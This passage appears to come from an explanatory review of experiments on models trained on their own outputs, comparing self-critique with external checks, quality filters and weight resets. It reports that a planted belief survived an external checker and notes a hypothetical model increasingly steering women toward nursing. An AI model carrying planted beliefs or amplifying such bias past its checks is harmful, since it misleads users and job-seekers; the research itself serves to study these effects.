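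An outside check reduces mistakes more than the model's own criticism does. In the experiment with the light, Ren and colleagues counted how many of the eight original examples the final rule explained. For an older version of GPT-3.5, the average was 4.8 with no check, 7.0 when the model criticised its own rule, and 7.7 when an external program tested it. The three conditions ranked in the same order for the other models that completed all of them. Guo and colleagues' quality filter also preserved systematicity, while the random filter had no detectable benefit, so the gain came from judging the passages rather than from discarding some. Replacing the Llama evaluator with one from another family, Flan-T5-XL, gave nearly the same result (0.47 compared with 0.48).

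Neither check removed a preference that it didn't test for. English verbs still became more regular under the quality filter, from 0.62 to 0.71. In the experiment with the light, the planted belief about the screen appeared in 80% of GPT-3.5's final rules with the external program and in 70% with no check. The program didn't filter out the belief because rules with and without it could explain all eight examples. Ren and colleagues count this as a success because they had made the planted belief the correct one, but the program would have passed a false belief just as easily. Likewise, checking replies to job-seekers for fluency and factual accuracy wouldn't stop a model from increasingly recommending nursing to women.

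Resetting the model to its original weights before each round was the most effective safeguard in the DPO experiments. For the biographies, it lowered the highest gap from 20.4 to 18.3 with seeded text but raised it slightly, from 18.8 to 19.7, with few-shot text, because the new data still carried the bias from one round to the next.

Speech developers can also avoid that by having a saved copy of the original backbone write every round's targets from text. A separate recogniser can supply any missing transcripts.
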